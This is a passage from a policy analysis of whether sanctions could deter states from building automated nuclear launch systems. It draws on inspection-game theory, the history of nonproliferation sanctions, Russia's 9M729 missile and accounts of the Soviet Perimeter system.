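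O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, describes a scheme American officials used in 1979 to rate verification, in which "high confidence" meant a 90 to 100% chance of detecting a violation. The scheme ignored false alarms, so a government could earn a perfect score by accusing everyone. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study defenders who are unsure who attacked them, or whether anyone did. They find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but that pursuing too much certainty can weaken it.

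O'Neill also shows that the accuser has to consider how likely a violation was before the evidence came in. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is building the system, and take d as 0.6 and f as 0.1. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 states are building and the accuser catches 30 of them. Of the 950 innocent states, 95 also look guilty. Only 30 of the 125 accusations, or 24%, would be right, and many governments would hesitate to impose costly sanctions with that much chance of error.

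Successful deterrence makes evidence of a violation harder to trust. If a good monitoring system frightens most states into complying, a suspicious reading is more likely to be an error. O'Neill does not regard this ambiguity as a defect, since it results from the other side's good behaviour. That seems right for a treaty whose parties mainly want compliance. The ambiguity is more troubling for a sanctions threat, because a government that doubts its own evidence may not punish, and a builder who expects such doubts will assume a low chance of punishment (q). Weissenberger points out a related temptation for the inspecting state, which would do best never to accuse anyone once the other side has decided to comply.

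Committing to sanctions in advance could strengthen deterrence. Governments that made the declaration Schwartz and Horowitz propose would risk their reputations if they later did nothing. Baliga and colleagues also find that advance commitment improves deterrence, though the defender should not promise to retaliate more after every signal. A good declaration would therefore specify what evidence would trigger sanctions and what evidence would be too weak.

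### Inspection games

So far we have treated d as fixed, but it depends on how hard other states look, which is a question for the theory of inspection games. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting legal obligations that they have an incentive to break (von Stengel, 2014). *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

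*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, is an early example. It models an inspector who must check a series of events, such as earth tremors that might be hidden nuclear tests, with fewer inspections than events. In the smallest version there are two events and one inspection. If the inspector always checks the first event, the other side can safely cheat at the second, and if the inspector always waits, it can cheat at the first. The inspector therefore has to be unpredictable, and so does the other side, because an inspector who knew when a violation was coming would check then. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, both choose at random with particular probabilities.

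Suppose an inspector can check only one of two events. The inspector scores one point for catching a violation, loses one for missing it, and scores zero if the other side complies throughout. The inspector should then check the first event only a third of the time. Saving the inspection is valuable because the other side will not cheat at the second event if the inspector can still check it. Under this rule, cheating early and waiting for a better chance are equally attractive to the other side. The probabilities can also describe how uncertain each side is about what the other will do, so the result does not require leaders to choose at random.

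When other states choose how often to search, a heavier penalty can lead them to search less without reducing cheating. Suppose a search always finds the system, the builder gains 10 from having it, and the average penalty for discovery is 20. The builder is indifferent between building and not building if other states search half the time. If the penalty doubles, it is indifferent when they search a quarter of the time, so in equilibrium they search less and the amount of cheating stays the same. That amount depends on what a search costs and how much harm a missed violation would do, since these determine whether searching is worthwhile. The political scientist George Tsebelis criticised economists for overlooking this, and for "mistaking the equilibrium mixed strategy of the opponent for a probability distribution", a line quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and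 Justice*.

Stricter penalties probably reduce monitoring less for nuclear forces than for offences such as fare dodging. Intelligence agencies watch other countries' nuclear commands for many reasons and would not stop just because a sanctions law had become stricter. But this possible effect is still a good reason not to assume that doubling a penalty doubles its deterrent effect.

Avenhaus and colleagues describe a solution they call leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side chooses. In the last example, a binding promise to search slightly more than half the time would leave the other side worse off, on average, if it built. But the potential builder has to believe the promise. Although it can count inspectors arriving at an airport, it has no such way to check how many analysts and intercepts are devoted to its command network, and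 the agencies involved would want to keep that secret.

The declaring states would also have to allocate their effort among several possible builders. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses this problem for two states. The inspector should spread effort across both if each extra unit achieves less than the last, but should pick one at random and concentrate on it if each extra unit achieves more. Penetrating a secret command network seems closer to the second case, since a half-successful operation may reveal almost nothing.

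### Models of hidden arming

Two well-known models cover the case where a state arms in secret and its rival must decide how to respond. Both are about preventive war, in which the rival attacks to stop a weapons programme before it succeeds. Neither includes sanctions, so applying their results to the August 2026 proposal requires some care.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment clearly, the threat of attack deters the state from investing and there is peace. If the investment might stay hidden, the state is tempted to finish the weapons before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. When neither peace nor war is the clear choice, both sides randomise, as in an inspection game. The formulas in the paper's appendix show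 that a better chance of detection makes preventive war less likely and reduces the share of such wars that are mistakes.

In those formulas, intelligence never produces false evidence of a programme. The rival still sometimes attacks an innocent state, because a lack of evidence does not prove that there is no programme. The false accusation rate, f, is therefore partly a policy choice. Governments that could not inspect a rival's command software might impose sanctions on suspicion alone, which would raise f however good their analysts were.

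A more hopeful reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva uses the run-up to the 2003 Iraq War to argue that weapons inspections make a secret programme more expensive to run, which makes a state's promise not to have one easier to believe. In the formula, inspections then reduce G as well as raising d, and they can help even if they never find anything.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how a rival responds to a nuclear programme over time. The rival monitors the programme imperfectly, delays attacking because of the losses war would bring, and attacks only when success seems imminent. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises their evidence from 219 cases. Rivals attacked preventively in about 6% of cases where intelligence put success less than four years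 away, and in 1.9% of cases where it seemed further off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than fourteen times as likely in the first group. In the model, better monitoring helps a rival catch an advanced programme, but it also reassures the rival when a programme is at an early stage. The rival may then relax, and the programme may succeed before the rival checks again.

A preventive attack can destroy the programme it punishes, whereas sanctions leave the launch system running while the economic harm builds up. War is also a much less credible threat against a state building an automated launch system, because that state would already have nuclear weapons. In Bas and Coe's model, the rival stops fighting and starts making concessions once the other side has the bomb. A bomb programme usually takes years, which gives the rival time to wait and watch, but a state that already has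 missiles, sensors and communications might connect them quickly. There could then be very little time between the system becoming imminent and being finished.

In later work, Bas and Coe find that a deal to stop a nuclear weapons programme is possible only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. Sanctions can enforce a deal made early in the programme. A late deal depends on the threat of immediate conflict and has to offer the state more generous terms, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building. Bas and Coe designed their model for states that do not yet have nuclear weapons. If its logic also applies to automated launch systems, sanctions have the best chance of working before construction has gone far, when there is also the least to detect.

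### Withholding and lifting the penalty

A threat to punish a state for building an automated launch system contains a promise not to punish it for abstaining. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this promise coercive assurance and argues that governments neglect it. Pauly also describes an assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable often make the promise less believable. For example, a law that imposes sanctions automatically makes the threat more believable, but the target may reasonably wonder whether the parliament that passed it would ever repeal it.

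Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. The coercer may be using negotiations as a cover for plans it has already made. It may also have tied the same sanctions to other grievances. The United States and Europe, for example, have imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine. If they threatened to keep those sanctions until Russia gave up automated launch, Russian leaders would expect the sanctions to continue over Ukraine anyway. A separate penalty tied only to automated launch would be more persuasive.

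Coalitions can also make it harder to promise relief from sanctions. Extra members make sanctions more painful, but one member may want more than the others and keep its sanctions in place after they have lifted theirs. The coercing government may also be divided. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions imposed over Russian interference in the 2016 election, so a president's promise of relief was not enough by itself. Relief can also be reversed. Friends of Europe's *The Iran nuclear deal redux* recounts that Iran went back to enriching uranium, up to 60%, after Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal. Leaders elsewhere could conclude that compliance brings relief only until the next American election.

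Once the system exists, the task becomes compellence. The government now has to give up something it has already paid for, and perhaps admit that it broke a pledge. Pauly, following Schelling, notes that a compellent threat often requires the coercer to start the punishment and then promise to stop it, whereas a deterrent threat need not involve any action.

Discovering the system can also weaken the threat, because other states would probably not believe the target if it then dismantled the system. Let d now be the chance that other states believe the system exists while the target keeps it, and let f be the chance that they still believe so after the target has dismantled it. Again using illustrative figures, discovery might raise d to 0.95, but people who have seen good evidence of a launch program will not easily accept that every copy is gone, so f might be 0.6. If q is 0.5 and C is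 40, the expected extra penalty for keeping the system is 7. This is less than the gain of 10, and the threat is weaker than in the second row of the table.

A confession could make matters worse by revealing more than the accusers knew. Pauly describes how Iraqi leaders in the 1990s admitted only what they thought outsiders already knew. Saddam Hussein eventually told advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Pauly proposes that coercers show the target what they already know, so that it has less to fear from admitting it. For a secret launch system, this might expose the source who reported it.

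### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that both sides know the numbers, but the builder acts on its own estimates. A spy service with excellent access deters nobody if its target thinks the network is secure. Revealing the access would make the threat more believable, but it would also help the target close the leak. The declaring states also do not know G. Weissenberger deals with this by considering three types of state: one that always complies, one that always violates and one that a threat can deter. If the inspecting state thinks it is probably facing the first type, heavy verification may do more harm than good, because most of the resulting accusations will be false.

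Weissenberger also finds that a small mistake near the boundary can make a threat fail completely. In the second row of the table, the threat succeeds by 12 to 10, but it would fail if the builder's true gain were 13. A government designing sanctions would therefore want a comfortable margin.

A leader who fears a coup may gain far more from the system than the country does, while ordinary citizens bear most of the harm from sanctions. Deterrence then depends on the leader's gain and whatever part of the penalty reaches the leader. Punishment also involves several states, so q may depend on whether the target's largest trading partner joins in. O'Neill's model and the formula both allow only violating or complying, which leaves out a state that builds every component but does not make the last connection.

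Finally, the formula describes a single choice, but monitoring continues for years. If other states have a 20% chance of discovering the system each year, they have a 67% chance within five years. A false accusation rate of 2% a year grows to nearly 10% over the same period, so the gap between d and f widens from 0.18 to about 0.58. This assumes that the chance of discovery each year is independent, which is optimistic, since a system that is well hidden in its first year will probably still be well hidden in its fifth. Longer monitoring also adds deterrence only if the builder cares about the later years.

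## Have sanctions stopped states from building weapons?

Sanctions have probably kept several countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but have rarely ended one already running. The closest precedent for the August 2026 proposal is the American response to a missile Russia developed in breach of a treaty. That response came late, and Russia kept the missile.

### The success rate

Researchers have argued about how often sanctions work since the 1980s, when Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott tried to count every case. The 1990 edition of their *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covered 115 cases from 1914 onwards and classed 40 of them, about a third, as successes. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 and accepted only five. Pape argued that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others, that there was no evidence the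 target had made the demanded concession in eight, that six were not economic sanctions, and that three were too unclear to judge. Elliott disputed the recount in the same journal, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, published in 2007, expanded the collection to 174 case studies.

Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve a political goal without help from force. That test is stricter than this question requires, because a government trying to prevent automated launch would be content if sanctions made the difference in combination with other pressure. But Pape's exclusion of trade disputes suits this question, because a government will change a tariff far more readily than the way it commands its nuclear weapons.

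Both counts consist almost entirely of imposed sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) presents the TIES database, which also records threats. Of its 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended with a threat alone. The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined and which cases are included. The target gave in at least partly in 27% of cases. Counting negotiated settlements, in which the sender usually concedes something too, raises the success rate to 41%. Also excluding the 388 cases that were still open or whose outcome the researchers could not establish raises it to 56%.

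On the strict definition, 51% of sanctions efforts by groups of countries succeeded, compared with 31% of those by single countries. Acting together may not explain the whole difference, because governments may find it easier to form a coalition when the target is weak or the demand is modest.

### Threats that work leave no sanctions to count

Imposed sanctions are a misleading sample for judging whether sanctions work. As Drezner (2003) explains in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, a government that would give in once sanctions began to hurt does better to give in beforehand and avoid the harm. The governments that wait for the sanctions are therefore mostly those that have already decided to bear them. Because of this selection effect, the cases that researchers can see differ systematically from the ones they cannot.

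Suppose 100 governments are tempted to build a banned weapon and the threat of sanctions deters 80 of them. The other 20 build it, and sanctions later persuade two of those to stop. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 10%, although the policy changed the behaviour of 82 governments.

Drezner tested the idea on 195 cases in which the United States had threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or the environment. American law sets out a formal procedure for making threats in these areas, so the threats were public. Drezner left out security disputes because both sides often keep threats in those disputes secret. The table compares the results with those in TIES, which covers all kinds of dispute.

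| Data | Success when the case ended with a threat | Success after sanctions began |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan and colleagues, all disputes | 262 of 567 (46%) | 314 of 845 (37%) |
| Drezner, trade | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Drezner, labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Drezner, environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |

Threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions in every row, though the gap in the broadest data is modest. It may be even smaller, because the first row counts unfinished cases as failures, and an unfinished case is more likely to involve sanctions that are still in force. Drezner's cases also concern matters such as fishing rules, on which a government can concede without fearing for its survival. Drezner accepts that success rates may be lower in security disputes but expects threats to outperform imposed sanctions there too.

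None of these figures measures the kind of threat that Schwartz and Horowitz propose. US laws make a standing threat to sanction almost any country that explodes a nuclear device or sponsors terrorism. Morgan and colleagues left out countries that comply with these laws, because most never planned to do otherwise and counting them would make threats look far too effective. A public declaration against automated launch would also be a standing threat. If no state then built an automated launch system, nobody would record a success or be sure that the declaration was the reason.

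Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Economic Sanctions* that standing threats work even better than explicit ones, since any government thinking about a nuclear test can expect sanctions without being warned. That is plausible but hard to check. Their review of the research also finds that explicit threats succeed more often when the demand is precise, when domestic groups can influence the target's policy and when the expected cost is high. The August 2026 proposal does not yet make a precise demand, and domestic groups have little influence over nuclear policy in Russia, China or North Korea.

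There is also some doubt about why threats work. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, tested six predictions from a standard bargaining model of sanctions. One was that targets give in more readily when the sanctions would cost the sender little, because the threat is then easier to believe. They found almost no support for the predictions. Senders and targets seemed to pay very little attention to each other's costs and stakes, especially once sanctions had begun. This is a reason to treat the deterrence formula as a guide to what should matter to leaders rather than a forecast of what they will do.

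### Miller's search for the hidden successes

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, applied the same reasoning to the spread of nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that penalised countries seeking the bomb, and the government began to apply them regularly. If the threat deterred anyone, it should have deterred countries that relied on the United States for trade and protection, because they had the most to lose. Miller tested this with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

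*Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the researcher, reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980. After 1980, only Iran and Iraq did so, and neither depended much on the United States. Miller concludes that dependent countries stopped starting programmes once the threat of American sanctions became credible. From then on, sanctions fell only on what Miller calls "insulated, inward-looking regimes", which were the least likely to give in. Sanctions looked like a failure because the threat had already deterred the countries more likely to give in.

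Sanctions rarely halted programmes that had already begun. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's doctoral thesis, uses Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a credible threat can stop an ongoing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Taiwan is the clearer example, since Pakistan eventually got the bomb. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA defected, and the United States then pressed Taiwan to shut down the research reactor at the centre of its programme. Taiwan complied because it relied on American arms and had no other protector.

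In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), four scholars review Miller's later book on the subject and find its central claim about sanctions largely convincing. Matthew Fuhrmann takes this to imply that without American policy there would now be far more than nine nuclear-armed states. Julia Macdonald points out, however, that exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group at about the same time and began restricting what they sold, which makes the effects of the sanctions and the restrictions difficult to separate. Andrew Coe adds that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons and worked with the United States to prevent it.

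These objections matter more for automated launch than for building nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons has to obtain uranium or plutonium, which suppliers can make difficult, but a nuclear-armed state already has the hardware for automated launch and can write the software itself. If export controls produced part of Miller's result, that part would not apply to automated launch. Any part that depended on Soviet help would not apply either, unless Russia and China joined the threat.

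Dependence on the United States made sanctions more painful, but the most dependent states were often allies under US protection, and having less need for a bomb of their own may also have held them back. South Korea and Taiwan both faced dangerous neighbours, so protection cannot have removed the temptation entirely. Still, a state that fears a US decapitation strike has no such protection, and a threat from Washington is likely to confirm its fears.

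### States that already have the bomb

Only the nine nuclear-armed states could build an automated nuclear launch system soon, and most of them differ from the countries that Miller found easiest to deter. Britain and France depend on the American alliance but have promised to keep humans in control and have little reason to break that promise. Russia, China and North Korea have more reason to fear an American first strike and depend far less on American goodwill.

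The threat might influence Israel and Pakistan most. Israel relies on American weapons, and Pakistan often needs loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has great influence. Both also have a reason to automate their launch systems, because they are small enough to worry about losing their leaders in a first strike. But the United States has tolerated Israel's nuclear arsenal for decades and would probably not punish it for automating launches. Pakistan, fearing India, tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite the threat of sanctions.

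India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite the threat of US sanctions. A 1994 US law required the president to cut off aid, arms sales and government credit to any country, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that exploded a nuclear device, and to oppose international loans to it. India had prepared a test in 1995 but called it off after American satellites spotted the work and US diplomats objected. In May 1998 a new Indian government hid its preparations more carefully and carried out five explosions. President Clinton offered Pakistan aid if it did not test. Pakistan was much poorer than India and more exposed to sanctions, but it tested within three weeks.

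The United States soon began to lift the penalties. In July, Congress exempted credit for food exports, in time for American farmers to sell wheat to Pakistan. Clinton eased many of the other measures in November. President George W. Bush lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A leader considering a forbidden system could reasonably conclude that sanctions would be lifted once the United States had other priorities.

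The threat of sanctions may have contributed to India's decision not to test in 1995, and neither India nor Pakistan has tested since 1998. But a government that is about to test has usually spent years and a great deal of money on its programme, so the threat comes when the temptation to test is strongest. Sanctions have done better at discouraging countries from starting weapons programmes than at preventing nuclear tests. Pakistan's decision to test after India did also suggests that if India or the United States appeared to have an automated launch system, a nervous rival might copy it whatever the economic cost.

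North Korea is the strongest counterexample to the view that heavier sanctions stop states from building weapons. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that month and tightened them repeatedly. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. Essentially every other country had it under sanctions in 2023, according to Felbermayr and colleagues, but it still has nuclear weapons.

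A bargain did more than punishment to slow North Korea's nuclear programme. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a think-tank commentary by Miller, notes that a 1994 agreement froze the country's plutonium production for eight years. The United States repeatedly delayed promised benefits, including sanctions relief, and North Korea started a secret uranium enrichment programme. Miller argues that American promises of relief have since lost much of their value. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and an invasion followed. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Libya is probably the most memorable of these examples for a government that wants an automated launch system because it fears for its survival.

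### Russia's 9M729 missile

Russia's 9M729 missile is the closest precedent because it involved a nuclear-armed state, a secret weapon, an accusation based on intelligence and an economic penalty aimed at the weapon's makers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles of the same range on ships or aircraft. On-site inspections ended in 2001, after which each side had to rely on its own intelligence.

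The treaty let states test cruise missiles intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had used this exception to develop the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. Coats said that Russia had probably begun developing it by the mid-2000s. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 kilometres. Either kind of test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia was also testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it had expected those tests to help hide the missile's development.

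American analysts therefore had to establish that two sets of flights involved the same missile. They had physical events to study and a treaty limit stated in kilometres, but the evidence was still difficult to share. The United States raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014, in the State Department's annual report on compliance with arms-control agreements. The report did not name the missile. Russian officials replied that they did not know which missile the Americans meant, and made their own accusations about American missile-defence launchers, armed drones and target missiles.

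By early 2017, American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile. That November, a White House official publicly identified it as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but insisted that it could not fly 500 kilometres. In January 2019, Russian officers displayed its launch canister near Moscow and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, because seeing the canister would not show how far the missile could fly.

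In December 2017, the US Commerce Department imposed an economic penalty by adding Novator, which designed the missile, and Titan-Barrikady, which makes launchers, to its Entity List. American exporters now needed a licence to sell either company anything covered by US export rules, and officials would normally refuse it. Neither company can have lost much. Washington had already sanctioned Novator's owner, the state arms manufacturer Almaz-Antey, in 2014 during the conflict in Ukraine. The United States also began research on its own missile in the forbidden range, which may have worried Russian planners more than the export rules did.

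The allies took longer to accuse Russia of a violation. In December 2017, NATO said only that the missile raised serious concerns. At their summit in July 2018, its members said that, without a credible Russian answer, a violation was "the most plausible assessment". President Trump announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, which dismayed several European governments. NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in violation that December, nearly four and a half years after the United States had publicly done so. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Russia kept the missile, and in October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing it at Ukraine since August. Another Ukrainian official said that one had travelled more than 1,200 kilometres.

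The 9M729 case is a very weak test of whether sanctions can stop a weapons programme. The penalty came more than ten years after development began, when Russia had already deployed the missile, and it cost Russia almost nothing. Europe and the United States imposed much heavier sanctions on Russia from 2014, but those were over Ukraine, so giving up the missile would not have lifted them. Nobody threatened to cut Russian oil exports or bank lending over the missile before its first flight, so the case cannot show whether such a threat would have worked.

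The case of Russia's 9M729 missile shows how reluctant governments may be to make a serious threat. The United States believed that Russia had broken a treaty with a precise limit, but it waited more than three years after saying so before penalising two companies. It had reasons to wait, since naming the missile might have exposed intelligence sources, its allies were not ready, and it still hoped to bring Russia back into compliance. Officials who suspected an automated launch system would have similar reasons for delay, and no treaty limit or flight tests to point to. They might act faster because the danger would seem greater. But a potential builder that remembered the 9M729 would think a prompt, painful penalty quite unlikely.

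The end of the treaty also helped Russia, because its missile was no longer illegal once the United States had withdrawn. A state that broke a future ban on automated launch might hope for the same result, with its accusers abandoning the agreement in frustration and perhaps building their own systems.

### How much leverage remains?

The 9M729 sanctions were deliberately small, so a larger penalty, if the declaring states can impose one, might still deter a state from building an automated launch system. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, argues that for sanctions to work, the senders must be able to hurt the target without too much harm to themselves, credibly promise to lift the sanctions, and limit the target's access to other markets and technology. Historical cases from the 1930s to the war in Ukraine suggest that gradual escalation and weak enforcement give the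 target time to adapt.

Russia has had time to redirect its trade. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that China and India took close to 75% of its crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26% in 2021. In *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) estimate that Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey became so much cheaper that the gains may have more than made up for the trade it lost with the countries that imposed sanctions. This seems too optimistic for the economy as a whole, since Western governments also froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and cut off much of its access to advanced technology. But because those measures are already in place, Western governments can no longer deter Russia by threatening to impose them.

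Sanctioning countries could still put more pressure on Russia. The United States did not sanction Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, until October 2025, more than three and a half years into the full-scale war. The obvious next step is secondary sanctions, which would punish the foreign banks, refiners and shippers that deal with Russia. These can be powerful. Felbermayr and colleagues report that American pressure on other countries' trade with Cuba has cost Cuba more than the direct American embargo. Doing the same to Russia would mean confronting China and India, and it could also raise energy prices for the countries making the threat. That would be a particular problem when oil is already expensive, as it was in 2026, when CNAS reported prices around $100 a barrel during the war between the United States and Iran.

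The coalition against Russia is also less united than it was in 2022. The United States did not join the European Union in lowering the price cap on Russian oil in 2025. EU sanctions need every member state's agreement and must be renewed regularly, so one government can delay them. Sabatini and Isard (2025) describe how officials and companies struggle to follow overlapping sanctions from different jurisdictions, and to coordinate even between departments of the same government. An extra sanctions programme for automated launch would add to that confusion unless the participants agreed on its terms beforehand.

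China could lose far more trade to sanctions than Russia, but it can also do more damage in return. In April 2025, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China answered with tariffs of 125% and restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. Both governments soon backed down, then agreed to a one-year truce that autumn after a second confrontation over rare earths. CNAS described extending the truce as a core focus of a later summit between Trump and Xi. An American president would have to be very sure of the evidence to risk that relationship over suspected launch software.

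Even sanctions on one person can disrupt contact between militaries. In 2018 the United States sanctioned the Chinese general Li Shangfu for buying Russian aircraft and missiles. Li became defence minister in 2023, and China refused to let him meet the US defence secretary while the sanctions remained. Sanctioning the officers in charge of a launch system might likewise cut off communication that both sides would need during a false alarm.

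North Korea has little ordinary trade left to lose, and Russia has weakened the monitoring of sanctions against it. In March 2024, after North Korea had become one of its main suppliers of ammunition, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, documented North Korean shipments of shells and missiles to Russia and the military help Russia gave in return. North Korea also raises money in ways that trade sanctions barely affect. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

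A joint threat through the Security Council is unlikely because Russia and China can veto new sanctions and no longer reliably accept old ones. When Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, under a procedure created by the 2015 nuclear deal, Russia and China refused to recognise them. China now has the most economic leverage over both Russia and North Korea. It buys Russia's oil and accounts for nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade. It has also endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A private Chinese threat to cut trade with either country over an automated launch system would probably be a stronger deterrent than anything the United States could add to its existing sanctions.

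## What did outsiders know about the Soviet Perimeter system?

As far as outsiders know, no state has come closer to an automated nuclear launch system than the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. American intelligence tracked a 1984 test of it, but the public did not learn the test's purpose until 1993, after people who had worked on the system began talking to researchers.

### How Perimeter works

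Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces who helped develop Perimeter. Other accounts broadly agree with his on the main steps.

The leadership first has to switch the system on. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, calls this step the preliminary command. It launches nothing by itself but allows command posts to send a launch order later, according to *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026). *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) adds that the activating message contains part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff, the top military body, otherwise withholds so that lower ranks cannot fire without permission.

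The system then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detects one, it checks whether the link to the General Staff still works. In Yarynich's account, if the link works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system treats the leadership as alive and shuts down. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 history by the journalist David Hoffman, describes three officers in a globe-shaped room deep underground.

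Those officers can launch the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets broadcast the launch order to the missile fields during a flight of about half an hour, and the surviving silo missiles launch without any action by their crews. Later versions could also send the order to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

On this account Perimeter is semi-automatic, because the officers still decide whether to fire. It also gave a Soviet leader with an ambiguous warning an alternative to launching at once, since retaliation would still be possible if the warning was real. Podvig recounts a case from Yarynich's book in which the missile forces' command centre sent the preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error.

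### The automatic version

Soviet designers considered removing the officers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises Podvig's description of an early design in which, once someone had activated the system, the command rockets would launch automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The planners dropped the design because they feared they might not be able to stop the system.

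Some officials still wanted a fully automatic system. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" was getting too little attention. Leaders would have activated it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The document, published on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), is the best evidence that no such system was operating in 1985, because Belyakov was well placed to know. Perimeter itself stayed secret, even though a deterrent normally depends on the adversary knowing about it.

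In the early 1990s, a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officials about Perimeter and many other subjects. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, collects their testimony, which is the source for the first four rows below.

| Who | When | How automatic the system was |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | 1992 | Once switched on in a crisis, it would launch all missiles on sensor readings, even with every command centre destroyed |
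| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff adviser | 1992 | The Soviets considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous, and better early warning made it unnecessary |
| Vitaly Katayev, Communist Party arms adviser | 1993 | Operational by the early 1980s and triggered by sensors, but someone had to activate it by hand |
| Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a missile institute | 1993 | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |
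| Blair | 1993 | "Totally automated", apart from a small team carrying out mechanical procedures |
| Yarynich | 2009 | Officers in the bunker received launch authority and made the decision |

These accounts can't all be right. Surikov has Korobushin advising against a system that Korobushin said existed.

Accounts of Perimeter are confusing partly because "automatic" can refer to several steps. Missiles can fire without their crews even when an officer ordered the launch. Podvig complained in 2006 that Blair had confused this feature with an automatic decision to retaliate. Katayev called the system "not completely automatic" because a person had to switch it on, but a system that needs a person only for activation is still an automated nuclear launch system. The small team Blair described is also ambiguous, since its members might have been deciding whether to retaliate or merely carrying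 out a procedure. By 2007 Blair was describing the retaliation as "semi-automatic".

The evidence favours Yarynich's version. He worked on the system, Hoffman and Podvig reached the same conclusion, and Belyakov's complaint makes little sense if the Soviet Union already had an automatic system. But most of the witnesses were recalling, years later, a secret programme that some of them knew only in part.

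### What could foreigners see?

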